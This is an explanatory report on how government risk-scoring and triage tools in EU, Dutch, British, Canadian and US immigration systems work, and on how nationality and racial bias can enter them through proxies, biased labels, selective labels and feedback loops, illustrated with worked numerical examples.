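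The regulation expressly permits nationality and residence as indicators, and an advisory board cannot change that, although Statewatch describes both as examples of "prohibited" indicators. The note is more useful as a warning about particular combinations of traits. For example, Frontex might have good evidence about a smuggling network in one city, but it would need to show why it could not describe the risk without flagging the city's whole population.

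Frontex will not know each applicant's race, but it could check for racial bias using census figures, which can show who lives in the places that an indicator covers. If one indicator covers Detroit and another covers a mostly white city with a similar overstay rate, Frontex could compare how many people each one flags. Census figures are only a rough guide, because people who travel to Europe may differ from their neighbours.

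How Frontex will evaluate the rules was still under discussion in spring 2026. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reported that the board met in Warsaw on 14 and 15 April and discussed evaluations both before and after the rules come into use. An advance evaluation can detect an obvious proxy such as Detroit, but only a later one can show whether the people the rule flagged overstayed more often than others.

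### The postponement and the planned visa rules

ETIAS has missed several launch dates, including one in May 2023. In August 2026 the EU postponed the launch indefinitely because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). eu-LISA's management board was due to discuss a revised plan in September.

By mid-October, ETIAS still had no new launch date. Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that the EU wants the Entry/Exit System to be completely stable before ETIAS launches. The delay has one benefit for the screening rules, because Frontex will have a longer record of overstays when it writes the first indicators.

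The system faces legal as well as technical obstacles. Statewatch cites a March 2026 Frontex report that warned of a growing risk that the data protection documents would not be ready. Frontex blamed this partly on the Commission, which had not delivered legal guidance due in 2024. A Belgian human rights group has also challenged the system in a case now before the EU's highest court.

Derave and colleagues note that the 2021 reform of the Visa Information System provides for a profiling algorithm for visa applicants that mirrors the one in ETIAS. Frontex's Central Unit would define its indicators too. If the Netherlands kept its own algorithm, Ama's form could then be checked against both Dutch and European profiles. If both relied on the same past refusals, the second hit would add very little information.

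### Fixed rules and learned models

The Dutch ministry emphasises that officials, not software, wrote its "if-then" rules. A learned model works differently. Its developers give it many past cases with known outcomes, and the software calculates how much each trait should count. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, adds up a weight for each trait and converts the total z into a probability:

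probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is about 2.718. Suppose a model has a starting value of −4 and adds 0.8 for being unmarried, 0.7 for being Ghanaian and 0.5 for a family visit. Ama's total is −2, which gives a 12% probability of overstaying. If the model also subtracts 0.6 for bookkeepers, her total falls to −2.6 and her probability to 7%. An authority that sent only people above 10% to the intensive track would then no longer send her there.

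The Dutch rules would probably ignore her job, because unmarried Ghanaian bookkeepers on family visits are unlikely to have made the 200 applications needed for a profile. The learned model avoids this problem by using bookkeepers from all countries to estimate the weight for her occupation. This can make its estimates more individual, but only if other bookkeepers' behaviour is a good guide to hers.

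Fixed rules are much easier to explain. An official with access to the data can tell Ama that her group had a refusal rate of 16.1% and that the threshold is 16%, and another official can check the calculation. People can also read a logistic regression with four weights, but not a neural network with millions. Developers can estimate which traits influenced the network's score, but these estimates may not accurately describe how it calculated the score.

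The table of thresholds is clear, but it omits the judgements behind it, such as why the limit is 16% rather than 12% or 20%, and why an asylum claim should count as a hit. It also makes Ama's treatment change abruptly when her group moves from 15.5% to 16.1%, although the risk has hardly changed. A learned model would normally raise her probability only slightly, but the authority would still need a cut-off to assign tracks.

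Many learned models stay the same until their developers retrain them. SigmaRed therefore overstates the difference between the two methods when it describes the Dutch algorithm as static and says that traditional learned models continuously update themselves. The Dutch thresholds also stay the same, but the profiles change because the ministry keeps each one for a month at most and the data behind them keep changing. Past cases determine which groups meet the definition of high-risk that officials chose.

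The two methods also differ in how easily people can test them for errors. A model that gives each of 1,000 visitors a 7% probability of overstaying predicts about 70 overstays, so it is wrong if 200 of them overstay. SigmaRed argues that the Dutch algorithm makes no predictions and so cannot produce a wrong grouping or a false positive. But in its recommendations, SigmaRed also warns of "misclassifications" if overstays from one country suddenly rise, which makes sense only if the profiles are supposed to indicate a real risk. The ministry could test the profiles by comparing how often people in each one overstayed after receiving a visa, although this would leave out everyone who was refused a visa.

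Neither method can correct for misleading evidence. If officers in Accra refused honest applicants too often, the Dutch algorithm would count those refusals towards the 16% threshold. A model trained to predict refusals would give Ghanaian nationality a higher weight. Training it on overstays would be better, but the data would then cover only people whom officers had admitted.

ETIAS could use either method or combine them. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA would permit AI in the system, but it remains unclear what for. For example, a learned model might find correlations in the travel statistics, which Frontex officials would then write down as fixed indicators. Kofi would face a simple rule about young cooks from Toronto, but that group could have been chosen because of a model that neither he nor the official reviewing his application could examine.

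The choice of method also affects what happens when an authority removes a sensitive trait. If the Dutch ministry deleted nationality from its seven traits, an auditor could confirm this by reading the rules. But the place of application would still partly indicate nationality, since most people who apply in Accra are probably Ghanaian. A learned model could approximate nationality even more closely by combining the place with occupation, age and purpose of travel. An auditor could measure how closely by training a second model to predict applicants' nationality from the remaining data and counting how often it was right.

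## Scoring systems in Britain, Canada and the United States

Much less is public about how Britain, Canada and the United States score migrants than about the Dutch visa system, whose thresholds outsiders can check in an audit that became public. Most of what is known comes from freedom of information requests, lawsuits and a few official documents. Canada's model sorts visa applications, as the Dutch one does, but several of the British and American tools are used on people who already live in the country and may face electronic tagging, detention or deportation.

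### How Britain's IPIC tool selects cases

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an enforcement caseworker should consider next, and for what action. The department explained how it works in a freedom of information dispute before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), Home Office staff wrote IPIC's "business rules", each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. The software applies each rule to the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the caseworker gets a list with the most important cases first. The Home Office says it did not train the tool on past cases, so IPIC resembles the Dutch "if-then" rules more than a learned model.

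The actual conditions are secret, but suppose a rule recommends that a caseworker consider removing anyone who has lost their last asylum appeal, has a valid passport on file and has no new application pending. It would select a Ghanaian who meets all three conditions, but not an Eritrean who meets the other conditions but has no passport. This rule does not use nationality, but it would select more people from countries whose embassies readily issue passports.

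The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to obtain IPIC's manuals. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* lists data about detention, health, vulnerabilities and GPS tracking among the tool's inputs. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that the inputs also included ethnicity. Without seeing the tool's rules, outsiders cannot tell whether ethnicity influences its recommendations or only helps the Home Office check them for bias.

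The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. The Home Office says that IPIC does not advise on whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and that it is not used in decisions to impose removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International found training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, "returns" and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. Both accounts could be literally true if the tool recommends that a caseworker review someone's bail conditions but does not recommend new ones. The distinction would matter little to Kwame, because a caseworker might never have considered deporting him this year if the tool had put his file at the bottom of the list.

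### Why accepting a recommendation is easier than rejecting it

Caseworkers can accept or reject each recommendation, but they have to explain their decision only if they reject it. They can also change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. Privacy International argues that this design pushes busy officials towards accepting.

Explaining rejections could add considerable work. If a caseworker gets 40 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to explain each rejection, rejecting half of them would take an hour of writing, while accepting them all would take none. The Home Office could reasonably say it needs the explanations to find faulty rules. It could also learn from the reasons for acceptances, and asking for both would remove the incentive to accept.

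The Home Office says that, as safeguards, it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and checks a random sample of data from its rules each year. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not start the recommended action, because the caseworker must still enter that action in the main casework system.

A high acceptance rate would not prove that officials accept the recommendations without checking them, because the rules might be good. A better test would be to give the same files to two groups of caseworkers, show the recommendation to only one group, and compare their decisions. If Kwame's file led to removal action much more often when caseworkers saw the recommendation, the tool would be influencing their decisions as well as saving them a search.

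The department withholds the conditions because it fears that migrants would use them to make their cases look unimportant. The person who requested the documents objected that a list of the tool's recommendations would not let anyone do this, since migrants would also need to know how much each factor counted and be able to change the factors. The ICO examined the unredacted documents and sided with the Home Office. The objection still seems strong for general information, such as whether IPIC makes recommendations about bail conditions, because Kwame could hardly evade a rule just by knowing which decisions it concerned.

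### The harm score for GPS tags

Another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), assesses people who wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. Bail lets them live outside detention while their case continues. Officials review each tag every three months. The tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person must wear the tag. It also recommends either keeping the tag or switching to a portable device, which requires the person to submit biometric data several times a day.

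The Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 of these reviews in 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. A mistaken score can keep someone's movements under constant surveillance for months.

Campaigners know less about the EMRT's safeguards than about IPIC's. The annexes to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include a redacted data protection impact assessment for IPIC, which is an authority's review of the risks of using personal data. They also include training materials and review forms for the EMRT, but no impact assessment. Privacy International alleges that the Home Office may never have carried one out.

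### The complaint and the regulator's response

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint about both tools with the ICO. In its summary, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group claims that the Home Office does not properly tell people how it uses their data, has no clear legal basis for the tools, reuses data collected for other purposes, and allows decisions with too little human involvement. It wants the ICO to order the department to stop using the tools to process data in enforcement operations.

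Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. The publication also asked the Home Office for comment but quoted no reply. In the earlier dispute, the department said that IPIC makes no automated decisions and that "no profiling is used".

The ICO accepted that description in November 2024, but its decision may be a poor guide to the complaint's chances. The earlier case was about which documents the Home Office had to disclose, and it did not cover the EMRT. A tool that gives people a harm score is also much harder to describe as free of profiling. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still described IPIC as "opaque" in October 2026.

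The ICO has since criticised the Home Office over another system, Helios, a platform for border watchlist records that the department launched on 2 October 2024 (*Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Under the old system, a dedicated team could correct mistakes in real time. Helios users had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data, but the department had set up no process for doing so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

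In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system until October 2025. By March 2026 officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The ICO states in its summary that inaccurate data led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, but in its detailed findings it describes this only as a possibility.

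The Home Office's main defence of IPIC is that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. Helios, which is not part of the complaint, shows a weakness in this defence. A caseworker can still approve a bad recommendation if the file contains a false entry, and spotting the error does not help much if nobody can correct it.

### The test for sham marriages

The Home Office also uses software to decide which engaged couples to investigate for a sham marriage, one entered into only for an immigration advantage. Registrars refer couples to the department if, for example, a foreign partner has neither settled status nor a suitable visa. An automated triage tool then gives each couple a "pass" or a "fail". If officials decide to investigate, the couple may have to wait 70 days to marry instead of the usual 28.

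The tool uses eight risk factors, including the couple's age difference and shared travel history, according to an article in the Dhaka Courier. The Home Office refuses to publish the full list. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that has challenged the tool, describes it as a machine-learning algorithm.

Unusually, some results by nationality are public. A graph in the Home Office's equality impact assessment showed fail rates of roughly 20–25% for couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner. The Public Law Project considers these rates out of proportion to the four nationalities' share of migration to Britain. That comparison is weak, because a nationality can account for many migrants but few marriages to people who need a visa. Comparing the fail rates of referred couples is more informative.

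The Dhaka Courier reports a later finding that couples with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those with a partner from Bangladesh, the next most affected country. Because the finding covers investigations rather than fail results, part of the difference could come from officials' decisions after the triage.

Neither figure measures how often the tool is wrong. Suppose officials investigate 200 Albanian and 100 Bangladeshi couples out of 1,000 each. If they find 100 sham marriages in the first group and 50 in the second, half of the investigations in each group were justified. If they find only 20 among the Albanians, nine out of ten of the Albanian couples investigated went through the process needlessly. The Home Office could publish the number of investigations and of sham marriages found for each nationality without disclosing its criteria.

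The Home Office may not have closely analysed how the tool treated different nationalities. When someone requested the full analysis, the department said it held no further information, according to an Information Tribunal document. The Public Law Project also found no evidence, apart from the tool's own results, that the most affected nationalities were more likely to enter sham marriages.

In early 2023 the tribunal refused to order disclosure of the criteria. But it accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination" and noted that the charity could challenge this separately through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. The tribunal only had to decide what the Home Office must publish, so its remark was not a ruling that the tool was unlawful.

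On 16 February 2023 the Public Law Project sent the Home Office a formal letter, the first step towards a judicial review. The group argued that the tool indirectly discriminated by nationality and that officials did not seem to review every "fail". The Home Office agreed to keep a "human in the loop", and no court judgment is known. The Dhaka Courier reports that the difference between Albanians and other nationalities existed despite this promise. Human review can catch individual mistakes, but reviewers who see mostly Albanian cases will still investigate mostly Albanians unless they reject a larger share of Albanian cases than of others.

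### How Canada learned from past visa decisions

If Ama wanted to visit Kofi in Toronto, she would need a Canadian visitor visa, and a machine-learning model would help sort her application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines this system using Canada's official impact assessment, a peer review by its National Research Council, and online discussions among applicants.

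The model, a decision tree, learned from applications that officers had approved or refused. It sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose officers decided 10,000 past applications and refused 1,000 of them. Of the 4,000 applicants who had visited Canada before, they refused 80, or 2%. Of the 6,000 who had not, they refused 920, or about 15%. Whether an applicant has visited Canada would then be a useful first question, because the two groups have very different refusal rates. The software then divides each group with further questions, such as whether the applicant has a job. Ama has never visited Canada, so this invented tree would put her in the group with the higher refusal rate.

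Because refusals are rare, a model that predicted approval for everyone would be right 90% of the time in this example but could not sort applicants by risk. The developers therefore used under-sampling, leaving out some of the approvals during training. If they kept all 1,000 refusals but only one in nine of the 9,000 approvals, the branch for earlier visitors would contain about 436 approvals and 80 refusals, and its refusal rate would appear to be 16% instead of 2%. Developers have to test the finished model on applications with the normal mix of approvals and refusals, or they will greatly overestimate how often officers refuse people.

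The tree is trained on refusals, so it predicts officers' decisions rather than whether applicants will overstay, and it can reproduce officers' mistakes. The published impact assessment gives little detail about which traits the model uses or how it defines the complexity tiers it sorts applications into.

The National Research Council called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the model every three months. It also recommended trying more complex methods such as neural networks. The immigration department kept the decision trees because they are easier to understand. This was a sensible choice for a public authority, although it does little for applicants if they cannot see the model.

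### What the Canadian model may decide

Canadian officials decide two main questions about a visitor. Eligibility includes the purpose of the trip and whether the applicant will leave on time, while admissibility includes security and criminal convictions. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer always checks admissibility and makes the final decision on the visa, and may reconsider eligibility if new information comes up.

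The impact assessment also states that officers do not learn the triage rules or see the system's analysis. This is a stronger safeguard than the Dutch arrangement, in which officers see the track and a brief description of the hit. But a Canadian officer assessing Ama's eligibility could still infer that the model did not approve it automatically. The department could prevent this by sending officers some randomly selected easy cases too.

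Canada rates automated systems on a scale from 1 to 4, and this one received a 2, for moderate and reversible effects. The department separately rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive findings. This reasoning leaves out the effect on applicants who do not get a positive finding. If the model automatically approved the eligibility of 60% of applicants from one country and 15% from another, it would refuse nobody, but a much larger share of applicants from the second country would have to wait for an officer's assessment.

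Whether such a gap exists is unknown. The department reports that it has documented procedures for testing the system for bias, but many of these materials are not public. Canada occasionally releases visa refusal rates by country, but these combine the effects of the model, officers' judgement and real differences between applicants, so they cannot be used to determine whether the gap exists.

### Applicants' accounts and the Chinook spreadsheet

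Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specific to visitor visas. The researchers then closely read the posts in those three topics, which made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

Applicants mostly tried to work out what officers wanted. One user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stopover and was refused for insufficient funds. Others compared waiting times after the official estimate rose from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would harm their chances later.

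These accounts show that official documents about a model do not help applicants much with the decisions they receive. The accounts are weak evidence of whether the model is fair, because people with problems are probably more likely to post and applicants usually cannot tell what the model did with their files. An officer must have refused the transit visa, because the model cannot refuse anyone.

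Critics often confuse this model with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that Canadian visa officers have used since 2018. Chinook summarises many applications in a simplified view so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained that officers rely on these summaries and use standard refusal texts that barely mention the applicant's evidence. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions.

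If both accounts are right, the triage model could send Ama's application to an officer because of patterns in other people's cases, and Chinook could then lead the officer to overlook important details in her own. A bias test of the triage model would not detect the second problem.

### How the United States screens travellers

US Customs and Border Protection uses the Automated Targeting System (ATS) to decide which travellers to inspect more closely. Its data include airline bookings, visa and ESTA applications, earlier border crossings, law enforcement records and watchlists. The system checks travellers against known people and against rules that describe suspicious patterns. In early privacy documents, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that ATS gave numerical scores to cargo but not to travellers. A match can still lead an officer to take someone aside for questioning,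 so it serves the same purpose as a risk score.

In the opinion article *Where AI Meets Racism at the Border*, Gurmu, Sugiyama and Uwajeh (2025), who advocate for migrants, argue that the system perpetuates bias about who is likely to overstay. They cite Nigeria, which the United States added to its travel restrictions in 2020, and claim that the software has since rated Nigerians and similar applicants as riskier.

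A political decision could enter the system in this way, but the article cites no figures on how often the system flags Nigerians. The example is also a poor fit, because the 2020 restrictions on Nigeria applied to people who wanted to settle in the United States, not to tourists who might overstay, and President Biden revoked them in January 2021. A convincing test would compare how often the system flags people of each nationality with how often they overstay.

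DHS regularly publishes estimated overstay rates by country, but not the corresponding rates of ATS flags, which this comparison also requires. Travellers can request the booking data that the government holds about them, but DHS exempts the risk assessment from disclosure. Ama could therefore find out that her travel agent had misspelled her name, but not that she had been questioned because of a rule about young women from Accra.

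### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013 to help decide whom to detain. An officer enters details such as the person's criminal record, family ties, length of residence, and any illness or disability. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high. It originally used these ratings to recommend detention or release, or to refer the case to a supervisor, but officers could overrule it.

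In 2015 the DHS inspector general found that the tool was time-consuming and not effective at determining whom to release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. The software could still rate someone as low-risk on both scales, but it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the tool rated as low-risk, according to data that emerged through litigation in New York. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

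The software change cannot explain the whole drop, because supervisors could still release people and the Trump administration had called for much more detention. But a low score offered very little protection once managers no longer wanted to release people. In the resulting lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, a federal judge concluded in 2020 that the office was probably following an unlawful policy of refusing release to nearly everyone, and ordered it to assess people individually.

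An audit of the scores alone would not have detected this change, because the tool could have rated every racial group with equal accuracy before and after 2017 while the consequences of a low rating changed completely. The New York release rates are not broken down by nationality or race, so they cannot show whether the change affected some groups more than others.

Individual scores may matter even less under newer detention rules, because a low flight risk makes hardly any difference when an officer treats someone as ineligible for release on bond. In July 2025 ICE told staff to treat people who had entered the United States illegally as ineligible, even if they had lived there for years.

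### ICE's newer scores and maps

ICE uses another score for the people it monitors outside detention, who numbered around 180,000 in 2025. The "Hurricane Score" uses machine learning to estimate how likely someone is to abscond, on a scale from 1 to 5, and helps officers decide how closely to supervise them. According to Gurmu and colleagues, the private company B.I. Incorporated supplies the score, and the factors behind it are secret. Someone with a high score may have to report more often or wear an ankle monitor, without knowing whether a missed appointment, a new address or something else raised the score.

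The company also supplies monitoring services to ICE, which creates a possible conflict of interest, since stricter supervision can mean more business. This does not prove that the company inflates the scores, but it is a good reason for ICE to publish how many people in each risk category abscond, broken down by nationality.

ICE has also bought software that combines data from many databases. In April 2025 it gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. The contract describes a platform that would help officials choose whom to deport first, track people who leave voluntarily and manage deportations from start to finish. Its stated priorities include violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed visas, groups that pose very different levels of danger.

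404 Media reported in January 2026 that Palantir's ELITE tool shows officers potential targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. An ICE officer described the tool in sworn testimony in the Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests. The score rates how reliable the address is, not how dangerous the person is or how likely they are to flee, so a harmless person with a well-documented address could score much higher than a violent criminal who moves often.

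Such a map can also affect people who are not on it. If officers go where they see the most targets, they will tend to choose neighbourhoods with many immigrants, and may then question neighbours about whom they have no information. ICE would also have to record whom its officers stop, because testing whether the addresses are correct would not measure this effect.

ICE uses RAVEn to find patterns across data from domestic agencies and offices in more than 56 countries. Gurmu and colleagues refer to a "RAVEn score" that they say has a large effect on migrants' lives, but they do not explain what it measures or which officials use it. Their description fits a search and analysis platform better than a scoring system.

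The article also discusses Asylum Text Analytics, software that US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses to look for fraud in asylum applications. The software can flag applications that contain similar phrases or stories, since copied stories can be a sign of fraud. But two honest applicants who speak a rare language may have used the same translator, so their applications could resemble each other more than those of two Spanish speakers, who have thousands of translators to choose from. The article gives no error rates, so the size of this problem is unknown.

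### Which systems have published results by nationality

Results for particular nationalities are public only for the British sham-marriage tool, and they do not include how many of the investigated couples had sham marriages.

| System | Who acts on the result | Public results by nationality or race | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: IPIC | Enforcement caseworker | None | Conditions in the rules |
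| Britain: EMRT | Official who reviews the GPS tag | None | How often officials follow the recommendation |
| Britain: sham-marriage tool | Official who decides on an investigation | Fail and investigation rates for some nationalities | Full list of risk factors |
| Canada: visitor visa triage | Visa officer; eligibility approval can be automatic | None for the model | Detailed rules and bias tests |
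| US: Automated Targeting System | Border officer | None; overstay rates by country are public | Screening rules and individual assessments |
| US: Risk Classification Assessment | ICE officer and supervisor | None; New York release rates cover low-risk people as a whole | How outcomes differ between groups |
| US: Hurricane Score | ICE officer who supervises the person | None | Factors and their weights |
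| US: ELITE | ICE officers planning arrests | None | How well the address scores work in practice |

The authorities could fill most of the third column for nationality without collecting new data, because immigration files normally record a person's nationality. They could also do so without revealing their rules, since a table showing how many Ghanaians a tool flagged, and how many of those flags proved justified, would not help Ama or anyone else evade the tool.

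## How racial bias enters a score and grows

A score is racially biased if members of one racial group get worse scores than equally risky members of another. This can happen even if everyone who builds and uses the score wants to be fair. A table of flags by nationality would show whether a tool flags some groups more often, but not why. If the tool flags 30% of Ghanaians and 10% of Thais, Ghanaians may overstay more often, or the data may exaggerate their risk.

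### Traits that stand in for race

A rule can disadvantage a racial group without mentioning race or nationality. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes one that Britain's Home Office introduced in August 2020. An application counted as "non-complex", and went to a more junior official, if it met at least three of four conditions:

- The applicant had recently visited Britain or Ireland, or lived in the EU or a few neighbouring countries.
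- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income.
- The applicant, or the person paying, had worked for the past two years.
- The visit would last less than a month.

Suppose Ama earns £5,000 a year and plans a two-week, £1,000 trip to London. She has never been to Europe and would spend 20% of her income, so she meets only two conditions and her application is "complex". A bookkeeper in Istanbul who earns £12,000 would spend about 8% of her income on the same trip, and would meet three conditions even if she had never been to Europe either.

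The income condition may still be useful, since an unaffordable trip can be a sign that someone is not a genuine tourist. The Home Office could check this by comparing visitors of the same nationality who met and failed the condition. If both groups overstayed equally often, the condition would mainly separate rich countries from poor ones.

Places can also stand in for race. Neal found that many of the Home Office's risk profiles in late 2022 used applicants' locations, and warned that location can correlate with ethnicity and religion. One profile's criteria included birth in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The software searched for place names as keywords, so it could flag one applicant and miss a neighbour who spelled the same village differently.

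### Records of refusals instead of conduct

A model learns from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases. Canada's visa model uses officers' refusals as labels, so it can reproduce the officers' mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 50 in each group would overstay. Officers refuse 100 applicants from the first country and 200 from the second because they distrust that country's banks. A model trained on refusals will rate the second group as twice as risky, although both groups are equally likely to overstay.

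*Experimental automation in the UK immigration system* (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, 2022) gives an example of a doubtful label. British officials reportedly ruled that a couple had failed to comply with a sham-marriage investigation because they did not provide six months of statements for a four-month-old bank account. If a case like this enters the data as a suspicious marriage, the software is trained on an official's mistake.

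Amnesty International criticises governments for reusing administrative data instead of collecting data on the behaviour they want to predict, citing re-arrest as a poor measure of re-offending. An authority could test its labels by having new officers review a random sample of refused applications, with names and nationalities removed as far as possible. If they would grant a far larger share of the refused applications from one country than from another, the original refusals are a biased label.

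### People whose conduct nobody observes

Overstays are a better label than refusals, but they can only be observed for people who were admitted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 Ghanaians apply, officers admit 500, and 5 of them overstay. The overstay rate among those admitted is 1%. If all 1,000 had been admitted, the rate could have been anything from 0.5%, if none of the refused applicants had overstayed, to 50.5%, if all of them had.

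The resulting error can make a group's risk look too low or too high. If officers admit Ghanaians only if they own a house and have a permanent job, hardly any of those admitted may overstay, and a model could underestimate the risk of other Ghanaians. If officers instead refuse many honest applicants because of prejudice, the data contain no evidence that those applicants would have gone home.

An office can partly fill this gap if it assigns applications to officers at random. Suppose a lenient officer admits 900 out of 1,000 applicants, of whom 27 overstay, and a strict officer admits 800 out of 1,000, of whom 16 overstay. If the lenient officer would also have admitted everyone the strict one did, 11 of the extra 100 visitors overstayed. So about 89 of the 100 additional people the strict officer refused would have left on time. Repeating this calculation for each nationality would show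 whether officers hold some groups to a stricter standard.

### More checks, more violations

Suppose 10,000 visitors come from each of two countries, and 2% of each group work illegally. Inspectors check 3,000 visitors from the first country and 1,000 from the second. They find 60 violations in the first group and 20 in the second, so the first group looks three times as risky in the records.

Dividing violations by checks corrects this error, since 60 out of 3,000 and 20 out of 1,000 are both 2%. But the authority must also record the checks that found nothing, and inspectors must choose whom to check at random within each group. Otherwise, differences between groups in how well inspectors select suspects will distort the comparison.

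The EU's Entry/Exit System should reduce this problem for overstays, because it covers every short-stay visitor from outside the EU. It will help much less with forged papers or illegal work, because officials find these only where they look for them.

### Chance in small groups

Small groups can look risky by chance, as in the Dutch system, and comparing many of them makes such errors likely. Suppose the true overstay rate is 2% for every nationality. If a country sends only 50 visitors, there is about an 8% chance that three or more overstay, giving it an observed rate of at least 6%. Among 40 such countries, about three would look at least three times as risky as they are. A country that sends 5,000 visitors would almost never look that risky by chance.

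Chance can make a small group of travellers look risky whatever their race, but countries whose citizens can rarely afford to travel are more likely to have small groups. Extra checks on these travellers can then preserve the error by finding violations that inspectors would have missed in other groups.

Analysts often correct for this by pulling the overstay rates of small groups towards the average. For example, if the average rate is 2%, an analyst could add 200 imaginary visitors, four of whom overstayed, to each country's figures. A country with three overstays among 50 visitors would then have an estimated rate of (3 + 4) / (50 + 200) = 2.8% instead of 6%. As more real visitors arrive, the imaginary ones have less effect on the estimate.

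### Britain's visa streaming tool

The Home Office's visa streaming tool, introduced from 2015, is the best-known case in which refusals may have fed back into a score. The software used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). According to the official report *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), the data behind it included known breaches of visa conditions. Temporarily deleting a single question was enough to turn some applications amber that would normally have been green.

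UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and people with those nationalities automatically got a red rating. Other nationalities could contribute to an amber or red rating when combined with other factors. One way onto the list was a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, illegal work and visa refusals. If red ratings led to more refusals, those refusals could keep the nationality on the list.

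Officers had practical reasons to follow the colours. The Croydon office expected them to decide 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red visit applications a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, this left 6 minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, by the official inspectorate for borders and immigration (ICIBI), adds that officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no adverse information had come up.

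The 2017 inspection report gives the results for visit visas at Croydon in January and February of that year.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Visas granted | 96.4% | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Visas refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |

UK Human Rights Blog puts the grant rate for green applications at around 99.5%, which does not match these figures. Either way, the large difference between green and red does not prove that the colours influenced officers, because a tool that correctly identified weak applications would produce the same pattern. Nearly half of the red applicants also got their visas, so a red rating did not mean automatic refusal.

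Other results raise doubts about how well the tool sorted applications. Among people applying to settle in Britain, Croydon granted 72.22% of red applications but only 62.5% of amber ones. ICIBI cites an internal review of Indian applications from September 2018, which found that officers had granted 65% of the red ones and 88% of the amber ones. The reviewers concluded that the criteria "could be tighter".

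When inspectors disputed particular cases, managers appeared to use the colour rating to justify the decision. This is the best evidence that the colours affected decisions. The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. UK Human Rights Blog reports the campaigners' claim that, according to the inspectors, the tool "had become" a de facto decision-making tool, but Neal describes only a concern that it "might become" one.

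### The legal challenge and what replaced the tool

In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, supported the claim. According to its barristers' summary in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the charity argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, and that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias.

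The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. A minister had earlier told parliament that it was an automated flowchart and involved no machine learning. Narita (2024), a thesis on Britain's digital border controls, reports that the department also denied the feedback loop and said that the streaming process did not store or transfer data. This would not rule out a loop, because even with a fixed flowchart, officials could feed refusals back into the tool whenever they updated the list of nationalities. UK Human Rights Blog is wrong to compare the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself, because people revised the list.

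The government withdrew the tool before the court could hear the case, so no judge decided whether the tool discriminated or whether the loop had increased refusals. Trendall (2020), in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, quotes the letter in which the Home Office said it would suspend the tool from 7 August and redesign it, but did not accept the allegations. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reports that the department also rejected Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people".

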